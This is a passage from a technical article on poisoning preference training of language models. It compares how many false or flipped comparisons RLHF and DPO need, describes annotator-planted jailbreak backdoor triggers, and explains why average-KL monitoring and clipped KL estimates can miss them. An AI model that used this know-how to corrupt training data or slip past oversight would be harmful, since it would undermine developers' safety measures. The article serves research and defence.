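The fraction on the left is at most about 0.278, which it reaches at $t \approx 1.28$. Nika and colleagues call this maximum $\xi_{\max}$. A comparison with a smaller gap has little effect on the weights, and one with a larger gap agrees so well with the fitted reward that its loss has almost no gradient. So producing the weights $\omega$ takes at least $\lambda\|\omega\|^2/\xi_{\max}$ comparisons, and an attacker who can choose $z$ freely needs no more than that, apart from rounding. The number therefore depends on how large the reward must be to produce the target policy.

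Without a KL penalty ($\beta = 0$), it can be very small. The best policy always picks the highest-scoring response, so the target only has to be ahead by some margin $m$. If there are $S$ prompts and $A$ possible responses to each, the number of comparisons the attacker needs is at most

$$\left\lceil\frac{m^2\lambda SA}{\xi_{\max}\,\sigma_{\min}^2(M)}\right\rceil,$$

where $M$ is a matrix of feature differences between the target and policies that differ from it in one choice, and $\sigma_{\min}(M)$ is its smallest singular value. As $m$ shrinks, this falls to a single comparison. The reference policy does not appear. When there are clean data, the upper bound becomes

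$$\left\lceil\frac{2n_0+\lambda}{\xi_{\max}}\left(\frac{m^2SA}{\sigma_{\min}^2(M)} + \|\bar\omega\|\frac{m\sqrt{SA}}{\sigma_{\min}(M)}\right)\right\rceil,$$

with $\bar\omega$ the weights fitted to the clean data. It grows in proportion to $n_0$.

With a KL penalty, a narrow lead is no longer enough. The exact solution from the first section, run backwards, gives the reward that makes the target optimal: $\beta\log(\pi^\dagger/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. For log-linear policies the corresponding weights are $\omega^\dagger = \beta(\theta^\dagger - \theta_{\text{ref}})$. Putting them into the formula for an empty dataset gives a sufficient number of comparisons,

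$$n_{\text{RLHF}} \le \left\lceil\frac{\lambda\beta^2\,\|\theta^\dagger-\theta_{\text{ref}}\|^2}{\xi_{\max}}\right\rceil.$$

Doubling either the KL coefficient or the gap between the target and the reference quadruples the attacker's bill.

With clean data present, Nika and colleagues give a bound that contains the KL divergence itself. For single responses it is of order

$$\frac{\beta^2\big(\mathrm{KL}(\pi^\dagger\|\pi_{\text{ref}})-\varepsilon'\big)^2}{\sigma^2\|\Gamma\|^2} + \frac{n_0}{\sigma^4},$$

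where $\varepsilon'$ is the tolerance in nats, $\sigma$ measures how well the clean data cover the least-covered direction, and $\Gamma$ is the average feature difference between the target and the trained policy. The constants are unspecified, so it yields no actual count. A companion result does: $(\lambda\|\omega^\dagger\|^2 + 2n_0\|\omega^\dagger\|)/\xi_{\max}$ comparisons are enough. With 1,000 clean comparisons, $\lambda = 1$, $\beta = 0.1$ and a gap of 10, that comes to about 7,200, or seven false comparisons for every clean one. For both kinds of RLHF the paper proves only upper bounds, so a cleverer attacker might manage with fewer.

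### The bounds for DPO

For DPO there are bounds in both directions. The version that Nika and colleagues study adds a penalty to the usual loss, $\frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta-\theta_{\text{ref}}\|^2$, which pulls the policy's parameters toward the reference. If the attacker writes the whole dataset and must land within a distance $\rho$ of the target's parameters, the number of comparisons is

$$n_{\text{DPO}} = 2\left\lceil\frac{\lambda}{2\xi_{\max}}\big(\|\theta^\dagger-\theta_{\text{ref}}\|-\rho\big)^2\right\rceil.$$

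The upper and lower bounds share this form but hold for different values of $\rho$. With clean data, the lower bound drops by $n_0$, since in the best case for the attacker every existing comparison already supports the target. The upper bound rises. Leaving out the tolerance, it is about

$$\frac{\beta n_0+\lambda}{\xi_{\max}}\,\|\bar\theta-\theta^\dagger\|\,\big(3\|\theta^\dagger\|+\|\theta_{\text{ref}}\|\big),$$

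where $\bar\theta$ denotes the parameters that clean training would produce.

The number of false comparisons needed with an empty dataset does not depend on $\beta$, because an attacker who can choose the responses can compensate for a smaller $\beta$ by making them more different. The table gives the counts for $\lambda = 1$ and an attacker who must match the target exactly. With a gap of 10, the log-odds between two responses can differ from their reference value by up to 20.

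| KL coefficient β | RLHF, gap 10 | DPO, gap 10 | RLHF, gap 20 | DPO, gap 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 360 | 360 | 1,437 | 1,438 |
| 0.5 | 90 | 360 | 360 | 1,438 |
| 0.1 | 4 | 360 | 15 | 1,438 |

Because the number of comparisons grows with the square of the gap, an attacker can use fewer if the reference moves between steps. Covering a gap of 20 against DPO takes 1,438 comparisons in one step, but 720 in two steps of 10 if the second starts from a new reference.

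### Why DPO seems to stay closer to the reference

Nika and colleagues compare the methods by dividing the lower bound for DPO by the upper bound for RLHF. They conclude that DPO becomes less susceptible relative to RLHF as the target gets farther from the reference, and therefore tends to stay closer to the reference under attack. The table is consistent with this for small $\beta$. At $\beta = 0.1$, poisoning DPO takes about 90 times as many comparisons as poisoning RLHF.

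This advantage comes from the extra penalty, which equals $\frac{\lambda}{2\beta^2}\|\omega\|^2$ when written in terms of the reward that a DPO policy implies, $\omega = \beta(\theta - \theta_{\text{ref}})$. With $\beta = 0.1$, the same $\lambda$ restrains DPO's implied rewards 100 times as strongly as it restrains an RLHF reward model. If the developer multiplied DPO's $\lambda$ by $\beta^2$, the two learners would minimize the same function and end at the same policy. In the log-linear setting, the advantage in the theorem therefore mainly reflects a stronger penalty.

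With $\lambda = 0.01$, the 360 comparisons in the table become 4. DPO as Rafailov and colleagues defined it doesn't have the penalty, so $\lambda = 0$. A single unopposed comparison then pushes the log-odds up without limit, because the loss keeps falling as the preferred response becomes more likely. The reference and $\beta$ do not stop this. In practice, training ends while the log-odds are still finite, and honest comparisons push them down.

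### Experiments that found DPO easier to poison

The experimental evidence seems to point in the opposite direction. In *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?*, Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B with DPO on 42,537 comparisons about harmlessness. Their main attack flipped the labels of some comparisons and added a trigger to the prompts, so that the model would behave harmfully only when the trigger was present (a backdoor). They poisoned between 0.1% and 5% of the data, with $\beta = 0.1$, and concluded that 0.5%, or about 212 comparisons, was enough to poison DPO, compared with at least 4% for PPO.

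The 0.5% applies only when the attacker picks the most influential comparisons, which requires access to a model already trained on the clean data. The 4% for PPO comes from earlier experiments by Javier Rando and Florian Tramèr. When Pathmanathan and colleagues ran both methods with 10% of the comparisons poisoned at random and the same $\beta$, the results were similar. They also report that choosing comparisons by reward difference had not helped against PPO in the earlier work. They suspect, but did not test, that PPO's two stages, fitting a reward and then training on it, make a selective attack less effective.

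Even for DPO, 0.5% is somewhat optimistic for the attacker. The next table gives scores after five passes through the data. Each score is the reward for responses without the trigger minus the reward for responses with it, measured by a reward model trained on clean data, so a higher score means a more effective attack.

| Model | 0.5% at random | 0.5% selected | 1% selected | 4% at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
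| Llama 2 7B | 0.08 | 2.46 | 2.95 | 3.02 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.14 | 1.62 | 4.57 | 3.01 |
| Gemma 7B | −0.12 | 2.49 | 5.00 | 5.25 |

On this measure, an attacker must poison 1% of comparisons by selection to match, or nearly match, the effect of poisoning 4% at random. For Llama 2, GPT-4's harmfulness ratings give the 0.5% claim more support, with 3.42 out of 5 for 0.5% selected and 3.43 for 4% at random. With selection, the attack clearly needs several times fewer comparisons, by a factor that depends on the model and the measure.

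Without a trigger, the attack required far more flipped labels. Pathmanathan and colleagues had to flip 25% of the labels, even when they selected which ones to flip, to get the same effect as flipping 50% at random. They call this impractical.

The theorem and the experiments conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because they concern different situations. Nika and colleagues' DPO has the extra penalty, while Pathmanathan and colleagues used the ordinary loss. The theorem gives the number of comparisons needed to reach a complete target policy at the exact optimum. The experiments measured how harmful the answers to 200 test prompts became after a few passes of training, and more passes generally made the poisoning worse. The attacker in the theorem writes new comparisons, while the experimenters altered existing ones. Honest labels do almost nothing to counteract a trigger that never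 occurs in the clean data, which probably accounts for much of the difference between 0.5% and 25%.

The theorem is also weak for a dataset of this size. With 42,537 clean comparisons and $\lambda = 1$, the lower bound for DPO is zero unless the gap between target and reference exceeds about 109. With $\beta = 0.1$, the gap must exceed about 8,600 before the theorem proves that DPO is harder to poison than RLHF. Below that, it doesn't establish which method is more vulnerable.

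A smaller experiment supports the view that the choice of loss is secondary. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) describes an attack that plants false information through user feedback, developed against KTO, a method that learns from ratings of single responses. The attack had comparable effects when the researchers used DPO with 2,000 comparisons, 10% of them poisoned. They attribute the vulnerability to optimizing preferences relative to a reference policy, but results from two losses are weak evidence for such a general claim.

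### What one flipped label does

A labeler who can only flip labels cannot build the ideal comparisons that Nika and colleagues assume. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* analyzes this weaker attacker for log-linear DPO, with the same extra penalty. Let $z$ be the feature difference between the preferred and the rejected response, and let $q = (\theta-\theta_{\text{ref}})^\top z$ be how far the policy has moved toward the preferred one, in log-odds, since the reference. The comparison contributes $-\beta\,\sigma(-\beta q)\,z$ to the gradient of the loss. After a flip it contributes $+\beta\,\sigma(\beta q)\,z$. Since $\sigma(\beta q)+\sigma(-\beta q)=1$, the change is

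$$\beta\,\sigma(\beta q)\,z + \beta\,\sigma(-\beta q)\,z = \beta z.$$

The shift in the gradient from a given flip therefore depends on neither the current policy nor the reference. For the target to be the optimum of the poisoned loss, the flips must cancel $g^\dagger$, the gradient of the clean loss at the target, which does depend on the reference. Feature differences have norm at most 2, so each flip shifts the gradient by at most $2\beta$, and the attacker needs at least $\|g^\dagger\|/(2\beta)$ flips.

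The paper notes that a smaller $\beta$ weakens each flip, so cancelling a fixed $g^\dagger$ may take more of them. But when Pathmanathan and colleagues tested backdoor attacks on 4% and 5% of Llama 2's training data, a lower $\beta$ made the poisoning more effective. That fits the $\exp(2\Delta/\beta)$ cap, which rises as $\beta$ falls.

This is because $g^\dagger$ also depends on $\beta$. The part from the comparisons has the same factor $\beta$ as the flips, so the factor cancels, but the part from the extra penalty, $\lambda(\theta^\dagger-\theta_{\text{ref}})$, lacks that factor. A lower $\beta$ can therefore raise the number of flips needed when the penalty is strong. When the penalty is weak or absent, a lower $\beta$ helps the attacker, because a smaller change in reward is enough to reach the same policy.

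In the medicine example, the clean data favor the warning in 90 of 100 comparisons, the reference policy warns half the time, and the attacker wants a policy that warns only 10% of the time. With $\beta = 1$, this takes 80 flips, as before. It takes 65 with $\beta = 0.5$ and only 46 with $\beta = 0.1$. At any $\beta$, the first 40 flips bring the comparisons to an even split. With $\beta = 0.1$, six more turn an even policy into one that omits the warning 90% of the time.

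Flipping a label also has more effect than adding a comparison. With $\beta = 1$, an attacker who can only add copies of the same comparison needs 800 to match the effect of 80 flips, since 90 honest labels remain in the data and must be outnumbered nine to one. An attacker who can choose the responses freely, as Nika and colleagues allow, needs about 630. Their counts for added comparisons are therefore a poor guide to what a dishonest labeler could do by flipping labels on existing pairs.

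For a neural network, the shift from one flip has a similar form but changes as the policy changes, so the counting argument holds only near the current policy. In RLHF, a flip shifts the gradient of the reward model's loss by an amount that does not depend on the KL coefficient $\beta$, which takes effect later, when the developer trains the policy on the poisoned reward.

### Whether a distant target is impossible or only expensive

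In Nika and colleagues' setting, an attacker can install any target policy despite the KL penalty by scaling up the reward in proportion to $\beta$, provided that the reference policy gives every response a positive probability. Language models normally meet this condition because their softmax layer gives every token a positive probability, at least when the developer samples from the full distribution.

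The number of false comparisons needed can still be prohibitive. Suppose the reference policy gives a harmful answer once in a million times, and the attacker wants the trained policy to give it half the time, in place of a safe answer that the reference nearly always gives. The log-odds must rise by 13.8, which takes a reward gap of $13.8\beta$. With $\beta = 0.1$, the harmful answer must win 80% of its comparisons with the safe one, which takes four false labels for each honest one. With $\beta = 0.5$ the ratio is 1,000 to 1, and with $\beta = 1$ it is a million to 1. Even a few honest labels on the same pair are therefore very hard to overcome when $\beta$ is large, but not at the small values developers often use. The harmful answer must also appear in a comparison. A labeler who sees only samples from the policy would almost never encounter it, but one who writes responses could supply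 it.

Some targets become unreachable when the developer combines the penalty with other limits. If rewards can differ by at most one unit, $\beta = 0.1$ allows a log-odds shift of at most 10, and the harmful answer cannot exceed about 2% of responses, however many comparisons the attacker controls. A fixed dataset can also put targets out of reach for an attacker who only flips labels. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* proves that no set of $K$ flips can reach the target exactly if $\|g^\dagger\|$ exceeds $\sqrt{K}$ times the spectral norm of the matrix whose columns are the individual flips' gradient shifts. Otherwise, an attack may or may not exist, and deciding which is NP-hard in general. In the paper's experiments on real preference data, seven flips among 50 comparisons moved the policy measurably away from the clean one. However, the researchers had built the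 target from seven known flips, so the result does not show how often an attacker could reach a harmful target of their own choosing.

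## Backdoor triggers and extreme rewards: large changes at low average divergence

Developers usually track KL divergence as an average over many prompts. A backdoor changes behavior only when its trigger is in the prompt, so it can have almost no effect on that average. If the trigger appears in 0.1% of prompts and the policy diverges from the reference by 20 nats on each of them, those prompts add only 0.02 nats to the average. But a divergence of 20 nats is enough for the trained policy to nearly always give a response that the reference policy gives once in 485 million times.

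Sampling makes the change even harder to notice. A batch of 500 prompts has only a 39% chance of containing the trigger, and one triggered prompt raises the batch average by 0.04 nats. That increase would be indistinguishable from noise at the 6 or 10 nats that Ziegler and colleagues targeted.

### Penalizing divergence and limiting its average

A KL penalty still restrains the policy on rare prompts. In the standard objective, which Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, write out prompt by prompt, the KL term sits inside the average over prompts. A prompt that makes up a share $p$ of the training data contributes

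$$p\,\big(\text{expected reward} - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big).$$

A prompt's share of the training prompts multiplies its reward and its penalty alike, so it does not affect which policy is best for that prompt. The cap of $R/\beta$ on log-probability ratios therefore applies to each prompt separately, however rare. The cap can still be loose, since with $\beta = 0.1$ a reward range of about 2.5 is enough to allow a divergence of 20 nats.

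Suppose the developer instead maximizes the reward while keeping the average divergence below $\kappa$ nats. The policy can then diverge by up to $\kappa/p$ nats on prompts that make up a fraction $p$ of the total. If $\kappa = 10$ and the trigger appears in 0.1% of prompts, the limit on those prompts is 10,000 nats, which is effectively no restriction.

The best policy under such a limit has the same exponential form as before, but $\beta$ is now whatever value brings the average divergence to $\kappa$. If diverging on ordinary prompts adds little reward, $\beta$ can become very small, which raises the cap on triggered prompts. Ziegler and colleagues adjust $\beta$ toward a target divergence, which has the same weakness. The per-prompt guarantee requires a $\beta$ that does not fall when the average is low.

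### A backdoor planted by an annotator

*Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) reports an early experiment on backdoors in preference training. The attacker is an annotator who wants a backdoor that works for any harmful request. The annotator writes harmful prompts that end in a secret trigger, then marks the more harmful of two responses as preferred. To simulate this, Rando and Tramèr took Anthropic's public dataset of harmlessness comparisons, added the trigger to a random share of the prompts, and flipped the preference labels for those prompts. They trained Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters.

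The reward model was easy to corrupt. Without poisoning, the 7-billion-parameter version scored the safer response higher in about 73% of test pairs, whether or not the trigger was present. Poisoning 0.5% of the comparisons (212) lowered its accuracy on triggered prompts to 42.5%, so it usually scored the more harmful response higher. At 5% poisoning, that accuracy fell to 28%. Accuracy on ordinary prompts stayed at about 74% throughout, so a standard evaluation would not have revealed the problem.

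The policy was harder to corrupt. Rando and Tramèr tested it on 224 prompts, with and without the trigger, and scored the responses with a clean reward model. At both model sizes, the backdoor emerged only when they had poisoned 5% of the comparisons (Pathmanathan and colleagues give this figure as 4%). At that rate, the backdoor also worked on topics absent from the poisoned data, while responses to prompts without the trigger stayed harmless.

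Rando and Tramèr suggest that RLHF resists poisoning because it already tolerates disagreement among honest annotators. They also point out that during PPO the attacker controls some of the prompts but neither the responses nor their scores. They do not credit the KL penalty for this resistance. They say the penalty is meant to prevent mode collapse, in which a policy keeps producing the same few responses, and they mention $\beta$ as one of the settings tuned to avoid degenerate text. They did not test whether a different $\beta$ changes the attack.

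One of their results suggests that limited training, rather than the penalty, stopped the attack at lower poisoning rates. With 3% of the comparisons poisoned, the backdoor failed after one pass of PPO and succeeded after two. A second pass changes neither the reward model nor $\beta$, so the optimal policy stays the same. That policy therefore probably already included the backdoor, and the first pass ended before reaching it. Because rare prompts produce few updates, a policy can avoid learning a backdoor for a while even if the optimal policy includes it. An attack confined to prompts about murder also succeeded at 3%, though mostly on that topic.

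The 5% figure may depend on the rest of the pipeline. Sanderson and colleagues used the same preference data with a newer model, Qwen3 1.7B, and found that the attack had no meaningful success after PPO when 5% of the comparisons were poisoned but the SFT data were clean. Rando and Tramèr also included poisoned examples in SFT, which may explain the difference, although they report that their attack works without poisoned SFT data too.

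### Why compliance may be only a few nats away

The KL divergence between two distributions over whole responses is the sum of the expected divergences at each token. If a policy departs from the reference in its first few tokens and then continues as the reference would, only those first tokens add to the divergence. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda et al., 2024) presents evidence that refusals largely follow this pattern.

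On a benchmark of 330 harmful instructions, 96.1% of the answers from Llama-2-7B-Chat began with one of two stock refusal phrases. When the base model, which has had no safety training, was forced to begin its answers with a refusal, its share of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1%. Safety training can therefore achieve most of its effect by changing only the opening of an answer. On harmful answers, the KL divergence between the chat and base models was much larger at the first few tokens than later on.

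Conversely, when Qi and colleagues supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the chat model went on to produce harmful content in 42% of cases. They also fine-tuned the model on 100 harmful examples, which raised the attack success rate from 1.5% to 87.9% after six gradient steps. The largest changes were again at the start of the response.

Suppose the reference policy opens with compliance once in 1,000 times and continues accordingly. A policy that complies 99.9% of the time on triggered prompts diverges from it by about 6.9 nats on those prompts, however long the answer is. If 0.1% of prompts contain the trigger, the average divergence rises by only 0.007 nats. With $\beta = 0.1$, a reward gap of 0.69 is enough to raise compliance on triggered prompts to 50%. The divergence is smaller still if the reference is an SFT model with little safety training. The base model above gave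 harmful answers 68.6% of the time, so a policy that always gives them can diverge from it by as little as 0.38 nats. These figures are inferences from experiments on finished models and supervised fine-tuning, since Qi and colleagues did not poison any preference data.

Their attempted remedy supports the idea that it matters where in the response the divergence occurs. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful requests with refusals and 100 triggered requests with harmful answers. The backdoor worked 90.9% of the time after ordinary fine-tuning, but 10.9% of the time when a penalty held the first five tokens much closer to the original model than the rest. For a Gemma model, the rate fell from 82.3% to 1.9%. The tighter constraint reduced performance only slightly on most legitimate tasks, although Llama's accuracy after fine-tuning on math problems was 37.4%, compared with 41.7% with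 ordinary fine-tuning.

Another option is to make the reference policy's refusals deeper, so that compliance requires changes at more tokens. Qi and colleagues trained the chat model to return to a refusal after a harmful opening, and the attack that supplies five tokens then succeeded in only 2.8% of cases. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports a similar effect from running DPO in stages. Staged DPO suppressed unsafe tokens about three times as much as standard DPO, summed over the response, and the gain persisted between tokens 20 and 100. Such a model should be a better reference, because a poisoned policy would have to diverge further from it to produce a full harmful answer, but neither paper tests this.

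### Rewards with heavy tails

Like rare prompts, rare responses to a single prompt can allow large changes at low average divergence if some of those responses have extremely high rewards. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that a policy can then earn an arbitrarily high reward while staying arbitrarily close to the reference.

The result depends on how quickly high rewards become rare. Let $\bar F(t)$ be the probability that a response sampled from the reference policy has a reward above $t$. The reward distribution is *heavy-tailed* if $e^{at}\bar F(t)$ goes to infinity as $t \to \infty$ for every $a > 0$, so $\bar F$ falls more slowly than any exponential. Power laws are heavy-tailed, while normal and exponential distributions are light-tailed. The proof builds the policy as follows.

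1. Choose the desired gain in average reward, $c$, and a threshold $t$ much larger than $c$.
2. Take all the responses with rewards above $t$. The reference policy produces them with a total probability of only $\bar F(t)$.
3. Raise their total probability to $c/t$, keeping their proportions to one another, and scale all other responses down equally.
4. The average reward rises by about $c$ or more, because a share $c/t$ of the responses now earn more than $t$. The KL divergence is about $\frac{c}{t}\ln\frac{c/t}{\bar F(t)}$.
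5. Let $t$ grow. With a heavy tail, $\ln(1/\bar F(t))$ grows more slowly than $t$, so the divergence shrinks to zero while the gain remains.

The next table shows the divergence for a gain of about 10 under a power law with $\bar F(t) = 1/t^3$ and under an exponential tail with $\bar F(t) = e^{-t}$.

| Threshold $t$ | Share of responses above $t$ in the new policy | Divergence, power law (nats) | Divergence, exponential tail (nats) |
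|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

Kwa and colleagues extend the construction to language models, which can realize any distribution over responses with the right token probabilities. Conversely, they prove that if the rewards are light-tailed, a limit on the KL divergence does limit the average reward, and the possible gain goes to zero as the divergence does.

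With heavy-tailed rewards, the penalized objective also has no optimal policy. The normalizing term $Z$ in its exact solution is infinite for every value of the KL coefficient $\beta$, so increasing $\beta$ does not help.

For a poisoning attack, however, low divergence also limits how often the policy misbehaves. In the last row of the table, the policy behaves differently in only one answer in 100,000. Kwa and colleagues mainly worry that optimizing for these extreme scores will leave the model no more useful than the reference. An attacker would still need a large divergence on a given prompt to get frequent harmful answers to it, but not to get a rare, very damaging one.

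It is also unclear whether real reward models have heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues examined two open models with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. Rewards for 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model looked approximately normal, although the test on random tokens was ambiguous for the larger reward model. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high rewards. Using the best one 1% of the time would add over 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. But they could search only a tiny fraction of possible sequences, and nobody had poisoned these models. An attacker who controls the reward model could presumably give a few responses enormous scores, whereas a labeler who flips comparisons has much less control over how extreme the scores become.

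### What bounded rewards restore

Clipping the reward to a fixed range before training the policy rules out this construction. The cap of $R/\beta$ applies again, and no response can have a reward large enough for a tiny change in its probability to matter.

However, clipping can distort the goal. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, whose true rewards are heavy-tailed. If the developer clips its profits and losses, the agent can receive the same penalty for a ruinous loss as for a large one.

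Light tails do not make the reward correct. Kwa and colleagues prove that true quality can rise without limit as $\beta$ falls, but only if the error in the reward is independent of quality and quality has no upper bound. Poisoning violates independence almost by definition, because the attacker specifically raises the scores of bad responses. With bounded rewards, the developer knows how far the policy can move but not whether it will improve.

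### A chi-squared penalty

Another way to tighten the cap is to change the measure of distance. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, add a penalty based on the chi-squared divergence,

$$D_{\chi^2}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \frac12 \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\left(\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} - 1\right)^2.$$

The chi-squared divergence grows with the probability ratio itself, while the KL divergence grows only with its logarithm. In the opening example, where the KL divergence is 20 nats on 0.1% of prompts, it averages 0.02 nats over all prompts, but the chi-squared divergence averages about 240,000. A sample that includes triggered prompts would make the change obvious.

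The method, called χPO, needs a one-line change to DPO. Where DPO uses $\log z$, with $z$ the ratio $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$, χPO uses $z + \log z$, and it clips the resulting reward differences. The optimal policy then satisfies

$$\frac{r(y)}{\beta} = z(y) + \log z(y) + \text{constant}.$$

Both policies' probabilities sum to one, so at least one response must have $z \le 1$. For that response $z + \log z$ is at most 1, so for every other response $z + \log z$ is at most $1 + R/\beta$. Therefore no response can become more than $1 + R/\beta$ times as likely as under the reference. Under a KL penalty, the limit is $\exp(R/\beta)$.

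With rewards that span one unit and $\beta = 0.1$, the factor is 11 instead of 22,000. If the reference policy complies with a harmful request once in 1,000 times, the poisoned policy can comply at most about 1% of the time, compared with up to 96% under the KL penalty. This cap holds at the exact optimum regardless of the labels, so it also applies to poisoned feedback.

The protection covers only responses that the reference policy rarely gives. In the medicine example, the reference omits the warning half the time, so merely doubling that share removes the warning. The chi-squared term also does little to stop training from suppressing a response. Huang and colleagues show that a response's probability can still fall by a factor of about $\exp(R/\beta)$, as it can under a KL penalty.

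Their main theorem concerns honest errors. It assumes that the comparisons follow the Bradley–Terry model, the responses come from the reference policy, the set of trainable policies contains the optimal one, and the implied rewards are bounded. With a suitable $\beta$, the trained policy's true reward then falls short of any chosen policy's by an amount proportional to $\sqrt{C/n}$, where $n$ is the number of comparisons and $C$ is the average of $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ under the chosen policy. The trained policy therefore does about as well as any policy that the data cover adequately. Comparable guarantees for DPO depend on the worst-covered trainable policy.

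In an example from the paper, the reference gives a decent answer half the time, two rare answers with probability $1/(2n)$ each, and a worthless answer otherwise. One of the rare answers is excellent and the other is worthless, but the comparisons may include neither, so the fitted reward can score the worthless one as excellent. When this happens with $n = 1{,}000$ and $\beta = 0.05$, a policy trained with a KL penalty gives the worthless rare answer 96% of the time, compared with at most about 1% under χPO. An attacker could cause the same error on purpose by supplying false comparisons about a rare answer. The cap would still apply, but the theorem would not, because the labels would no longer reflect the true reward.

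A chi-squared penalty would also work against many heavy-tailed constructions. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the gain in average reward to at most $\sqrt{2 D_{\chi^2}\,\mathrm{Var}(r)}$, where the variance is over the reference policy's responses. A small divergence therefore guarantees a small gain whenever the variance is finite, as it is for the power law in the table. Tails heavy enough to make the variance infinite would still be a problem.

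### Estimated and clipped KL

These caps all assume that training uses the true KL divergence. In practice, developers estimate it by sampling responses from the policy and computing $\ell = \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ for each one. A few responses can have extreme values that destabilize training, so developers often clip $\ell$ to $[-\tau, \tau]$. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (Tang, Chen and He, 2026) analyzes how far the resulting estimate of the objective can be from its true value.

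They bound the gap by the sum of three errors. The sampling error shrinks as the developer adds prompts and responses. The reward-shift error is the reward model's error on its own training distribution, multiplied by a factor that grows with the chi-squared divergence between that distribution and the policy's. In the opening example this factor is about 700 if the reward model's training data came from the reference policy and the same mix of prompts, so even a small reward error could matter greatly. The clipping error is at most

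$$\beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[\,|\ell - \ell^\tau|\,\big],$$

where $\ell^\tau$ is the clipped value. More data do not reduce it, because the developer is now optimizing a different objective.

For a poisoned reward, clipping can remove the cap altogether. Once a response's log-ratio passes $\tau$, making the response more likely adds nothing to the penalty on each sample. Suppose the reference policy gives a harmful answer once in a million times, the poisoned reward for that answer is 0.7 higher than for every other answer, and $\beta = 0.1$. Under the exact penalty, the optimal policy gives the harmful answer about 0.1% of the time. With $\tau = 5$, the penalty on any sample is at most 0.5, which is less than the reward gap, and the optimal policy gives the harmful answer 95% of the time. The true divergence is then 12.9 nats, but the clipped estimate is 4.6. The clipping error in the bound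 is 0.83, on a reward scale that Tang and colleagues assume runs from 0 to 1.

The recommended choice of $\tau$ balances sampling noise against clipping error. With 1,000 prompts, four responses to each and 95% confidence, this rule clips the largest 14% of log-ratios. If a trigger appeared in 0.1% of prompts and produced the most extreme log-ratios, all of them would be clipped. The rule would need about 20 million prompts before the clipped share fell to 0.1%. The rule is sensible for reducing noise in an average, but the extreme values it clips may be exactly those that make up a backdoor.

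## Fixed and moving references over many rounds

A developer who trains in several rounds must choose a reference policy for the KL penalty in each round. A fixed reference is always the original model, while a moving reference is the policy from the end of the previous round. The caps so far apply to one round, and their behavior over many rounds depends on this choice.

### What each choice optimizes

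Xiong, Shi and colleagues (2024) compare fixed and moving references in *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning*. They used a version of DPO to train models to solve math problems with a Python interpreter. In each of three rounds, they sampled 30 solutions per problem, paired one that reached the right answer with one that did not, and trained on the pairs. They explain that training with a fixed reference optimizes the usual penalized reward, which they call the KL-regularized target. Training with a reference that moves every round optimizes the reward alone, because the penalty limits each step but not the total distance from the starting model.

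The idea of moving the reference each round comes from mirror descent, an optimization method from the 1980s. Each step of mirror descent maximizes the gain minus a penalty for distance from the current point, and the next step measures distance from the new point. When the points are probability distributions and the distance is the KL divergence, each step multiplies every response's probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and rescales, exactly as one round of preference training does at its optimum.

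Suppose that labelers in the medicine example make the same choices in every round and that $\beta = 1$. With a fixed reference, the optimal odds of a warning stay at 9 to 1 however many rounds there are. With a moving reference, they are 9 to 1 after one round, 81 to 1 after two and 729 to 1 after three. In the limit, the policy always gives the warning, as it would if the developer had maximized the reward with no penalty.

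Some regularization remains after any finite number of rounds. A single round with $\beta = 0.5$ also produces odds of 81 to 1. In general, $T$ rounds with the same reward and a moving reference have the same optimum as one round with a fixed reference and a KL coefficient of $\beta/T$. This equivalence helps in interpreting Xiong and colleagues' comparison, which used a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model and two standard math tests.

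| Training | KL coefficient β | GSM8K accuracy | MATH accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | – | 77.5% | 46.1% |
| Fixed reference | 0.1 | 79.9% | 48.0% |
| Moving reference | 0.01 | 81.7% | 50.1% |
| Moving reference | 0.1 | 83.9% | 51.2% |
| Moving reference | 0.5 | 82.8% | 49.7% |

The moving reference did better at every value of $\beta$. A weaker total penalty doesn't fully explain this. Three moving rounds with $\beta = 0.5$ correspond to a fixed reference with $\beta \approx 0.17$, a stronger penalty than the fixed-reference run used, yet they scored higher. The fixed-reference run also finished below the 81.5% and 49.1% that the moving-reference run with $\beta = 0.1$ reached after its first round, when both had the same reference. Xiong and colleagues suspect that reward optimization helps in math because checking the final answer gives a more accurate reward than general chat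 allows. They did not test poisoned feedback, which makes the reward less accurate.

Moving the reference may help partly because it makes optimization easier. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) constructs a problem on which gradient training with a fixed reference takes exponentially many steps. A large improvement over a fixed reference requires a weak penalty, and the probability of the best response can then collapse at first, even as the average reward rises. Moving the reference lets the developer keep a strong penalty, which makes each round easy to optimize, and still reach the best policy.

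### A common design

Many iterative methods change the reference policy during training. In *Just Say What You Want*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024) train a model for three rounds on comparisons it generates itself, using each round's model as the reference for the next. *Accelerated Preference Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment* (He, Yuan and Gu, 2024) treats this as the standard form of iterative preference training and cites four earlier papers that use it. *TPMM-DPO* (2026) also describes the latest policy as the typical reference for the next round. In reinforcement learning for reasoning, Huang, Jiang and colleagues cite ProRL and DeepSeek's methods as examples of resetting the reference.

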